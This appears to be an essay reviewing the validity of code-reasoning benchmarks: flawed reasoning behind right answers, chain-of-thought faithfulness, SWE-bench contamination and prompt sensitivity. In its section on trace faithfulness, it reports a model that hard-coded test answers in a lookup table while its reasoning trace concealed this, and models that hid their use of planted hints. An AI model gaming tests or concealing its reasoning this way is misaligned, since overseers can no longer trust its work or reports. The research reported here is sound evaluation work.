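Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tried to count the right answers that models reached through bad reasoning. They asked nine models to predict the output of 479 LiveCodeBench programs and explain each prediction. Experts with strong programming backgrounds inspected every interaction and classed an explanation as sound if it correctly described how the program gets from input to output. Each explanation behind a right answer received three independent labels from experts who didn't know which model had written it, and the team resolved any disagreements.

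| Model | Right answers (% of programs) | Flawed reasoning (% of right answers) | Right with sound reasoning (% of programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 55.1 | 17.3 |
| Mistral | 32.6 | 50.0 | 16.3 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 44.7 | 18.4 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 43.1 | 19.9 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 16.1 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6 | 10.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 3.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 97.3 |
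| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |

The weaker models rank differently in the last column, which is calculated from the other two. Llama 3.2 has more right answers than GraniteCode and CodeGemma, but fewer with sound reasoning. The correction makes no practical difference for GPT-5.2, since 0.2% of its right answers is a single program.

The high rates of flawed reasoning come from small models, most of them from 2023 or 2024, and few would count as reasoning models today. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 date from the end of 2025. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that these two and Qwen3-Coder may have been trained on LiveCodeBench. Both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 did much worse when they rewrote the programs, as a later section describes.

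### Problems with the design

Seven of the models received a message when their prediction was wrong and could try again, for up to five rounds. SemCoder and Mistral don't support follow-up messages, so they had only one attempt. The shares of right answers are therefore not single-attempt pass rates, and the comparison favours the models that could retry.

When a program can return only True or False, telling the model that its answer is incorrect also gives away the correct one. On the `isAcronym` task, GraniteCode first answered True. Told that this was incorrect, it answered False and explained that the first letters of "an" and "apple" are "an", when they are actually "aa". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give this exchange as an example of sound reasoning, but they give CodeGemma's answer to the same task, which was also False with a muddled explanation, as an example of flawed reasoning.

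A second printed example of reasoning that the experts judged sound has a similar fault. Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1–3 and 5–8. Its second attempt gave the right answer, 7, but the numbers listed in its explanation add up to only 6. If these examples are typical, the experts judged reasoning after a retry too generously, and the true share of flawed reasoning is higher than the table shows. Reasoning judged sound after a retry accounts for 18.9% of Llama 3.2's right answers and 13.8% of GraniteCode's.

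Some recoveries are more convincing evidence of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder predicted 3 for a program that returns 1, because it described a loop as running once when the loop never runs. After being told that its answer was incorrect, which ruled out only one of many possible numbers, it gave the right number and correctly explained why the loop doesn't run.

The order of answer and explanation causes a different problem. A language model writes text in order, so an explanation that follows the answer can't have influenced it. In the printed example, GPT-5.2 had to find the largest product obtainable from the numbers −4, −5 and −4. It first answered 80, then correctly answered 20 after the feedback. Both times the answer came before the explanation. GPT-5.2 may have reasoned privately before it answered, but the experts could only judge the text it displayed. The 0.2% is therefore good evidence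 that GPT-5.2 can explain the outputs it predicts, but weaker evidence about how it arrives at them. Asking for the explanation first would help, but it wouldn't show conclusively how the model reached its answer, for reasons discussed below.

### What happens when researchers label only right answers

The experts labelled only explanations that led to right answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out what this kind of selection does to a measurement. They gave models arithmetic tasks, changed a step, and checked whether the answer changed as it should. Let C be 1 if the original answer was right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responded properly to the change. The result for right answers alone then differs from the result for all answers by

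Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive if right answers and proper responses tend to occur together, and P(C = 1) is the share of right answers. Selecting only right answers raised the result by 7.4 percentage points for GLM-5.3, and it raised the result for all four models tested. This is partly because right answers come disproportionately from easy tasks, on which models also respond better to changes.

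The same formula applies to the labels if A stands for a sound explanation. The gap must be zero for Gemini 3, because all its answers were right. The gap could be large for Llama 3.2, because 61.4% of the programs have no label. The models' percentages also describe different sets of programs, because each model answered different ones correctly.

By contrast, *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examined only wrong answers. The four reasoning models it tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted outputs with 85% to 98% accuracy. The study sorted the errors behind the failed predictions into nine categories, such as miscalculation and skipped statements. This shows how reasoning fails when the answer is wrong, but it can't show how often the same errors occur when the answer is right.

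*Are They All Good?* (2025) labelled errors in both the reasoning and the code for 210 pairs from function-writing tasks. The reasoning contained errors 11.9% of the time when the code was correct, and even when the reasoning was correct, the code had errors 18.5% of the time.

### Does the written trace show how the model got its answer?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace valid if its steps are correct, and faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. Expert labels like those above test validity but not faithfulness, because a model could guess an output and then write a valid explanation for it.

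Much of the evidence that reasoning traces are unfaithful comes from experiments with hints. Researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and, when the model adopts that answer, check whether its trace mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic, in which reasoning models disclosed using the hint less than 20% of the time. Arcuschin and others (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning with ordinary prompts without hints.

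*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on code. It trained a small model, Gemma3-4B, to write programs that pass visible tests. The model often learned to put the expected answers in a lookup table, which passed those tests but failed the hidden ones. Its trace usually made generic remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table, so someone who read only the trace would have thought the model was solving the task. Three modified training methods made the table appear in the trace more often, though they didn't necessarily stop the model from using it.

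Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It could predict whether the model would call a tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When altering that activity flipped the decision, the trace often justified the new one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends. They could cut traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

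The main reply is that these results depend on how hard the question is. A model can answer an easy question without its trace, but on a hard one it may need to write down intermediate results to use them later. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 papers, one by Emmons and others and one by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

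Jia and Mu tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace by planting an error in the trace, cutting off the rest and making the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on a broad knowledge exam and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Because the kind of error varied between tasks, they also compared tasks using the same kind. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard, about 16 times the rate for grade-school problems.

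*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It measures how much earlier the answer can be read from the model's internals than from its trace. This measure was 0.417 on the knowledge exam and 0.012 on a set of harder, graduate-level science questions, where the answer could be read from both at nearly the same point.

For code, the best support for the reply comes from switching reasoning off. Chen and colleagues did this for three models on output and state prediction, without letting them run code, and accuracy fell by 33 to 55 percentage points. For example, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the answers it completed fell from 74.8% to 25.2%. The text of the trace, or at least the extra computation that goes with it, clearly contributes to the result.

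But a useful trace may still be incomplete. Jia and Mu measured whether the trace constrains the answer, which they explicitly distinguish from whether it reflects the model's internal computation. Their models were small, and none of the tasks involved code. Even if a hard coding task forces a model to write out its calculations, the trace could still leave out a shortcut such as the lookup table.

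CRUXEval's functions are short, and strong models now solve most of them easily. If the difficulty argument is right, traces are least informative about how the model got its answer on easy benchmarks like this one.

### Asking for the program's intermediate states

Researchers can avoid relying on the trace by asking the model more questions about the same program. A model that followed a loop should be able to give the values of its variables halfway through. REval, an earlier benchmark, tested whether models could predict which lines run and what value a variable has after a chosen line. Chen and colleagues extended the idea to longer programs, with 400 cases in Python and C++. In one task, the model has to give the values of three variables after 501 of a loop's 1,002 rounds.

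The strongest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, correctly predicted 93.0% of final outputs when the input led to a short run of the program and 77.0% when it led to a longer one. On the longer runs, it gave the correct state inside the loop in 65.5% of cases and just after the loop in 63.5%. A model can therefore score high on short runs and still fail often on longer ones.

A state question can require several values in a structured format, and one wrong value makes the answer wrong, so we can't conclude that the gap between 77.0% and 65.5% consists of lucky outputs. Chen and colleagues also caution that the tasks differ in several ways at once. The results without reasoning are more suggestive. On longer runs, DeepSeek's V4 Pro got 14.5% of the final outputs right but less than 1% of the states, so it probably didn't produce those outputs by careful tracing.

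*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison. It counted a problem as solved only if the model gave the correct output for every test input and every equivalent version of the program. GPT-5 did this for 84.62% of problems but correctly answered only 18.96% of questions about intermediate states. *CoRE* calls this "superficial execution" and attributes it to shortcuts.

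The other results suggest a less dramatic explanation. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's score on the state questions rose to 64.93%, and the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 9.73% to 67.60%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.95% without such a prompt, although it did much worse than GPT-5 on outputs. DeepSeek is unlikely to have understood execution more than three times as well as GPT-5. GPT-5 probably answered the state questions without working them out, but could work them out when asked. State prediction is therefore as sensitive to the prompt as the tests it is meant to check. The state questions were also asked separately from the output questions, so a model that gave a wrong state may still have had the right one when it predicted the output.

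*The Path Not Taken* (Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues, 2026) presents DexBench, a benchmark of 445 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the model predicts how a program behaves on an input. In the other, it must say how to change the input so that the program behaves in a specified way. Guessing or remembering one output helps little with the second task.

Some developers instead have the model include the program's states in its answer. Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), can write out a program's execution line by line, which researchers can check against a real run. It scored about 88% on CRUXEval this way and 94% with ordinary reasoning in words, but the line-by-line format used fewer than half as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write).

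*StepCodeReasoner* describes a training method that rewards a model for each correct state, and claims that this effectively eliminates right answers reached through flawed reasoning. That claim is too strong, because correct states show that the trace is valid, but the model could still have found its final answer some other way.

### Checking the stated cause of a vulnerability

A developer who is told that a function is vulnerable also needs to know why, because a wrong reason can lead to a useless repair. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program reads past the end of a piece of memory because of a call to `strncpy`, a function that copies text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the code as vulnerable, but it attributed the vulnerability to a call to another function, `sprintf`, and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice".

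Lu and colleagues tested ten models on the original and repaired versions of 114 documented vulnerabilities, using two prompts per version, for a total of 4,560 answers. Each answer contained a verdict and a stated cause, and GPT-5 compared the cause with a human-verified diagnosis. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong cause. GPT-5's judgements were about 95% accurate when checked against 400 cases that experts had coded by hand.

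The 30.3% comes from models that gave the correct verdict in 2,394 of 4,560 cases, or 52.5%. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 50%. Many of the correct verdicts must have been luck, and there is no reason to expect a good explanation for a lucky verdict. The figure is good evidence against trusting these models' reports, but it doesn't show how often a model that can do the task well would give the wrong cause.

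The figure also combines very different results. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1-8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples, but it flagged and named the right cause for fewer than 10% of all the vulnerable samples. At most one in eight of its correct flags therefore came with the right cause.

This method doesn't depend on whether the trace is faithful, because the stated cause can be checked against the real one however the model found it. But someone must establish the real cause first. The method also leaves the intermediate steps unchecked, since GPT-5 judged only whether the two causes agreed.

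### Comparing an agent's steps with a reference

Repository tasks rarely have a single cause or state to ask about. RACE-Bench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark of feature requests, instead compares an agent's work with a reference account of how developers made the change. The reference lists the goal, the relevant files, the functions to change and the broader steps. A language model summarises the agent's record in the same form, and the evaluation measures how much of the reference this summary covers.

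Agents that passed the tests had identified at least 95% of the necessary files and about 85% of the necessary changes to functions, but they matched only 52% to 57% of the reference steps. Patches that applied cleanly but failed the tests matched 21% to 33% of the steps. All the agents scored above 9 out of 10 for understanding the goal, whether or not they succeeded, so that score is almost no help in explaining why they fail.

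Liu and colleagues point out that the reference is only one valid way to build the feature, and an agent may have found another. A match of 52% therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of a successful agent's reasoning was wrong. A low match can indicate poor reasoning or a different good solution, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

The evaluation is also not fully independent of the outcome. If an agent's patch applied cleanly, the researchers filled in parts of its "reasoning" by working backwards from the patch. The patch also determines whether the tests pass, so some of the difference between successful and failed runs would appear however the agent had reasoned. DeepSeek models also helped write the reference, summarised the agents' records, judged the matches and powered the agents in the main experiment. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 evaluations and agreed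 with 97, which supports the matching but doesn't remove the circularity. A cleaner test would score only the plan the agent wrote before it changed any code.

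## Has the model seen the tasks before?

If a benchmark's solutions were in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, the model may fix a bug by recalling the solution instead of working it out, and it gets the same score either way. This weakens construct validity. It also weakens internal validity when researchers compare two models, since one may score higher because it trained on more of the solutions, not because it is better at fixing bugs.

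### How solutions get into training data

Benchmark solutions can enter training data even if nobody collects the benchmark itself. Wu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *BenchChecker* that companies prefer recent copies of public projects, so that models learn current code. A 2024 copy usually still contains a fix that developers adopted in 2019, and so contains the answer to a benchmark task based on that fix. Wu and colleagues found over 85% of the source projects and about 70% of the reference patches from six bug-fixing benchmarks in The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that ends in September 2023.

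A copy of a project contains the corrected code but not the issue that prompted the correction. Pull requests, release notes, online discussions and the benchmark's own published files connect the issue to the correction.

Most companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a task. One way is to ask the model for details of the task that it couldn't work out from what it is shown.

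### Naming the file from the issue alone

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name a file that needed changing, given an issue and the project's name but no code or list of files. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For popular projects outside SWE-bench, the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 53%, though its chart shows one model at 56%.

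The researchers also tried other SWE-bench tasks and newer issues from the same projects. Some issues mention a file path, so the researchers calculated separate results for those that don't. The averages below are calculated from the paper's charts.

| Source of the tasks | Correct file, all issues (%) | Correct file, no path in the issue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63.5 | 56.8 |
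| Newer issues, same projects | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Other popular projects | 50.4 | 37.4 |

Models can evidently name the right file for many tasks outside the benchmark, so a correct path is weak evidence that a model has seen a particular task. The gap in accuracy between benchmark tasks and other tasks is more informative. Liang and colleagues attribute part of this gap to familiarity with the projects in SWE-bench, but models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other projects, which suggests that they had seen the benchmark tasks themselves. However, the newer issues may have been harder, and some models may have trained on them too, since the researchers chose most of them to be newer than the benchmark, not newer than each model's training data.

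Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. Given only the issue, the models named every file that needed editing in 63% to 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They did so in only 8% to 19% of tasks in three comparison sets, one drawn from five other popular projects and two from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that adds new tasks every month.

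Part of this gap comes from the number of files each task involves. When Claude 3.5 also received a list of the project's files, it found at least one correct file for 87% of the January 2025 SWE-rebench tasks, but every correct file for only 43%. At least 44% of those tasks therefore required edits to more than one file. The corresponding minimum for SWE-bench Verified is about 8%.

A fairer comparison is how often the models found at least one correct file. From the issue alone, they did so for 71% to 73% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 30% to 45% of the others. Providing the file list closed the gap for the January tasks but not for the other two sets. The models could apparently name files in SWE-bench's projects without the list but needed it for less familiar projects. That suggests the fame of the projects matters, while the results on newer issues in the first study suggest that exposure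 to the tasks does. Both probably contribute, but neither study of file names shows that a model had memorized a fix, since a developer who knows Django well could also guess which file to open.

### Reproducing the fix

Other tests check whether models can reproduce the solution itself. Liang and colleagues gave eight models the code just before the lines that the reference patch changes, but not the issue. The models reproduced at least one changed section word for word in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers report no equivalent figure for new tasks, so it is unclear how many of these matches were short, predictable lines.

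A related test compares SWE-bench Verified with newer issues from the same projects. The researchers deleted the functions that the patch had changed, asked the models to rewrite them, and measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that also appeared in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues.

In a February 2026 study, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether other models had memorized SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details of the task from another model. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer added, and a second checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models tested (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the task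 description for some tasks. Claude, for example, reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models recall SWE-bench Verified tasks. Experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether it supplied details they hadn't yet shown. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, but this figure includes cases where a model named only a file or function, which models can often guess. Every model recalled parts of the patch or tests for more than 18% of tasks, which is the better estimate of how often models remember solutions.

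### How faulty tests reward memory

When hidden tests require details that the task description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that relies on the description. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace contained the parameter's name and the suggestion that Django had added it around version 4.1, information that appears in Django's release notes.

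This can put one model ahead of another with equal ability. Suppose 82 of 500 tasks have such tests, about the number OpenAI found faulty in SWE-bench Verified. If two models each solve 80% of the other 418, but one has memorized enough to pass half of the 82 and the other passes none of them, they score 75% and 67% overall.

As on SWE-Bench Pro, the highest scores on SWE-bench Verified are now too high to come from sound tasks alone. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models. That score would include at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict, but differences between models at this level are little evidence of differences in ability. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

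Memory also hides unfair tests from audits that start with failed tasks, because a model may pass such a test by remembering the fix.

### How much does exposure add to a score?

A model that can recite a fix may also be able to work it out, so recall rates don't measure how much a score is inflated. Comparing a model's patch with the reference patch is also inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can reach a similar patch by reasoning, or remember the idea and write it differently. The issue may also contain the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 manual check in which 32.67% of successful patches had solutions present in the issue or its comments. This is a flaw in the task and can occur without any exposure in training.

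Low similarity to a reference solution is also limited evidence that a model hasn't seen a task. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes restructuring existing code, found similarity scores of only 0.08 to 0.16 between the reference patches and two models' successful solutions. Scores this low make word-for-word copying unlikely, but the models could still have remembered the general approach.

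Wu and colleagues instead compared pass rates on all of SWE-bench Verified with those on "clean" tasks, whose fixes were probably absent from training. They first asked each model to complete rare fragments of a project's code, to test whether it had trained on that project. They then looked for the fix in the last version of the project before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. On models with known training data, this method separated seen from unseen tasks well.

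The best GPT-4 agent solved 22.4% of all tasks and 12.9% of the clean ones, a relative drop of 42.5%. Doubao-Seed, a 2025 model from ByteDance, solved 78.8% of all tasks and 74.7% of the clean ones, a relative drop of 5.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better. Another explanation is that having seen the tasks can't add much to the score of a model that would solve most of them anyway.

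The clean tasks are also harder. They include 25 of the 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but only 57 of the 194 that would take under 15 minutes. This may be because later work is more likely to alter a large fix, and a task counts as clean if its fix was altered. If the clean group had the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, Doubao-Seed's rate on it would be 77.6%, 1.2 points below its overall score. The same adjustment leaves a drop of 7.4 points for GPT-4, so exposure remains a plausible explanation for GPT-4's drop.

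On the one-to-four-hour tasks, the relative drop was at least 20% for each of the top ten agents. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely more on memory when bugs are difficult. However, the numbers are small, with Doubao-Seed solving 19 of the 42 tasks overall and 9 of the 25 clean ones. The ten results also aren't independent, because the agents attempted much the same tasks and seven of them used Claude 4 models.

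### Disguising the tasks

Rewriting a task removes familiar details but keeps the problem. For SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout each project, and rearranged and rewrote some of the code. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. The largest drop came from a model that attempted only the 300 tasks with the most evidence of recall.

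Unfamiliar names might make a project harder to navigate. To check this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This supports the memory explanation, but the same model lost only about a quarter of its successes when SWE-bench Verified tasks were disguised. A similar loss here would have been four or five tasks, and chance could hide a change of that size.

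Disguising a task also removes knowledge that a developer could legitimately use, such as how Django organises its files. A drop in score therefore measures how much the model relies on familiarity of any kind, including familiarity that would help in real work.

### Fresh, private and marked tasks

Using tasks created after a model's training cutoff is the most direct remedy, since the model can't have trained on their solutions. *SWE-rebench* describes an automated method that has collected over 21,000 Python tasks from GitHub, and its developers use a continuing supply of new tasks for a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's collection had 860 tasks in June 2026 (Andriushchenko, 2026, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*). The site marks a result as possibly contaminated if any of the tasks are older than the model's release.

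In the February 2026 round on SWE-rebench (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3% on 57 tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time was 80.9%, but the difference can't be attributed to memory, because the two sets come from different projects and may differ in difficulty. Even consecutive SWE-rebench rounds aren't comparable. Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% in January and 58.5% in February, but between the two rounds the organisers changed the tasks, removed an 80-step limit and began to supply the function names that some tests require.

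Small monthly sets make rankings imprecise too. The top ten entries in February were within 5.3 points of each other, which is about three tasks. Combining several months gives more tasks, but the older ones may predate the newest models. Whether a task is fresh depends on the model being tested, so a task that is fair for one model can be contaminated for its successor.

Private tasks stay useful longer than public ones. OpenAI recommends having experts write original tasks and keeping them unpublished, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Secrecy prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the faulty tests in public benchmarks. Researchers who test a company's model through its online service also have to send the tasks to that company. Writing original tasks and then publishing them, as Datacurve did with DeepSWE, ensures only that no solution was public before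 the tasks were released.

A marker string is a unique piece of text that benchmark designers put in their files so that companies can find those files and exclude them from training data. It works only if companies apply the filter and people keep the marker when they copy the files. A more basic weakness for benchmarks built from GitHub is that the original project and its release notes contain the solution without the marker. Password-protecting the benchmark files doesn't solve this problem either.

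Companies can also remove suspicious tasks after training. *SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic screened three SWE-bench benchmarks for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. This helps, but scores from two companies are hard to compare if each removes different tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI found recall to be much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch. By October, the best score on the repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, was 99.4%. Its developers blocked access to online solutions during the test, but note that those solutions were public before the evaluated models appeared and that their protocol can't prevent memorisation in training. The result shows that the best model can produce passing patches for nearly all of these tasks, but not how often it would do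 so for equally difficult tasks it had never seen.

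## How far does the wording of the prompt move the score?

Many benchmarks use one wording of the instructions for every model. Even when the tasks are sound and new to the models, this weakens internal validity if another wording would have reversed the ranking. Estimates of how much wording changes the score range from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points, largely because researchers use "prompt sensitivity" to mean several different things.

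### Rewording, changed information and corrupted text

"Return the longest word in the list" can be reworded as "Find the longest word in the list and return it". A developer would write the same function for both, so a difference in score between them counts as sensitivity to wording in the strict sense.

Adding information to a prompt is different from rewording it. A sentence specifying that the function should return the first of several equally long words resolves an ambiguity in the task, so a person would do better with it too. Corrupting the text with typos or misleading statements is a third kind of change, which tests how a model copes with bad instructions.

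Many papers combine these changes. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 programming problems in several ways and described the rewrites as faithful to the original meaning. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 42.1% fall to a 35.3% gain. They also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate from 1 to 10 how well each kind of rewrite preserved the original logic. Turning the problem into a story averaged 8.89, but adding "distracting constraints" averaged 3.82. One such constraint is that the input is a palindrome. A model that relied on this constraint could write a program that works only for palindromes, which would fit the new description but fail the old tests. The range of accuracy changes therefore can't be read as the effect of wording.

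### A missing instruction about exceptions

An exception is the error a Python program raises when it can't continue, for example when it tries to read the fifth item in a list of three. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, altered the inputs of CRUXEval's functions and collected 834 cases that raise an exception. They asked three models to predict the result, first with CRUXEval's original prompt, which doesn't mention exceptions. They then added an instruction and an example about exceptions, an instruction to track variable types, or both.

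| Prompt | GPT-5.2 (% correct) | GPT-5 Nano (% correct) | Gemini 3 Pro (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.8 | 72.0 | 48.6 |
| With exceptions | 80.6 | 88.5 | 98.2 |
| With types | 15.6 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| With both | 81.3 | 89.9 | 98.9 |

The original prompt requires a plain value and forbids extra information, so a model that predicted an exception had no permitted way to report it. GPT-5.2's score of 14.8% is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't predict exceptions. The missing instruction also affected the ranking, as GPT-5 Nano beat Gemini 3 Pro by 23 points with the original prompt but lost by almost 10 when the prompt included text about exceptions.

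Spiess and colleagues then tried the prompt with both additions on inputs that don't raise exceptions. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original CRUXEval inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, while the other two models gained about 0.3 points. The text about exceptions had helped a lot before, but the researchers never tested it alone on these inputs, so the results don't show which addition lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy. The combined prompt, as printed, also replaces one of the original's two examples and leaves out the phrase "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete". Any of these changes could have caused the fall. In about 4% of the cases it previously got right, counting original and altered inputs together, GPT-5.2 now predicted an exception that doesn't occur. The researchers found no cause for the other new errors.

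GPT-5.2 also fell to between 76% and 80% when the researchers kept the original prompt but changed the inputs or the programs, as the next section describes, so it scored 99% only when the prompt, program and input were all as published. This pattern is consistent with the model having memorized the benchmark, though the experiment didn't test for that.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models with three prompts for each type of task. One prompt came from an existing benchmark, and the other two were GPT-4o paraphrases of it, checked by hand. Results were fairly stable for code reasoning (predicting inputs and outputs) and for translation between Python and Java. Most models kept the same rank with every prompt, and none moved more than five places. Results were much less stable for vulnerability detection, test generation and code review.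 Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked from 3rd to 18th, depending on the prompt.

Ranks can exaggerate the effect of prompt wording when scores are close together. In code review, 21 of the 26 models have average scores between 30.0% and 31.7%, so a change of one point can move a model many places. In code reasoning, the averages range from 28.8% to 98.1%, and the same change would rarely matter. Part of the difference in rank stability between the two tasks therefore comes from how far apart the models' scores are.

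In vulnerability detection, the model must give a yes-or-no verdict, and the prompt's wording may also affect how readily it answers yes. The models that Gao and colleagues tested differed widely in this, flagging from 9% to 93% of vulnerable functions. A wording that makes a model slightly more likely to answer yes could change many verdicts even if its knowledge of security stays the same.

These paraphrases changed the instructions around a task, while Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, changed the task descriptions themselves. Their method, PromptSE, used a DeepSeek model to rewrite each description in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, 90 times in the style of programmers with different moods and personalities, such as a frustrated beginner or a confident senior architect. The function's name and types stayed the same. Fourteen open models, most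 of them since replaced, then wrote 16 solutions for each prompt.

The average change in a task's pass rate was 7.8 percentage points for light rewriting, 8.2 for moderate and 7.8 for heavy. If wording were the main cause, heavy rewriting should have changed pass rates more than light rewriting did. Some of the change is probably chance, because the measure ignores whether a task's pass rate rose or fell, so random variation between samples always counts as change.

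Ma and colleagues conclude that performance and stability are largely independent. The correlation between them was −0.43, which wasn't statistically significant, but with only 14 models the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.88 to 0.25. The data are also compatible with a strong tendency for better models to be less stable. The most stable model was the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, but its stability could be misleading because a model also counts as stable if it fails nearly every task under every wording.

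The stability index behind these comparisons, called AUC-E, is hard to read. It combines stability at the three strengths of rewriting, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

AUC-E = (E₁ + 4E₂ + E₃) / 9

The weights add up to 6, not 9, so a model unaffected by rewording would score 0.667. Readers who assume the scale ends at 1 would think the smallest model, at 0.646, was only moderately stable, when its score is almost the maximum.

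Wording can matter more when the request includes a vague goal. *RobuNFR* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added requirements such as speed or readability to coding tasks, with ten wordings of each. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. It wrote a fast but wrong formula when the prompt began "Optimize for performance", and a correct one with "Keep performance in mind". Across the GPT and Claude models tested, the standard deviation of the pass rate between wordings was 0.48 without such requirements and 2.48 with them.

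However, the ten wordings do not all mean the same thing. "Ensure the code is readable" is an instruction about the result, but "Evaluate different coding practices for readability" is literally a request for a comparison. Some of the 2.48 therefore probably comes from differences in meaning.

### Evidence that wording hardly matters

*Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) tested three models on 1,000 charts, giving them a picture of each chart and asking for code that would reproduce it. It compared a standard prompt with a one-sentence version and a reworded version, keeping the system message and output format fixed. No model's score on any of the three measures varied by more than 0.3 points across the prompts.

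This is consistent with the larger effects in other studies. In the chart test, nearly all the information is in the picture and the prompt only identifies the task, whereas rewording a HumanEval description changes the text the model must use to work out the task. The chart scores are also averaged over the whole test, so gains on some charts cancel losses on others, while PromptSE's measure is designed to count both. A model can easily have a steady benchmark score and still be unpredictable on a particular task.

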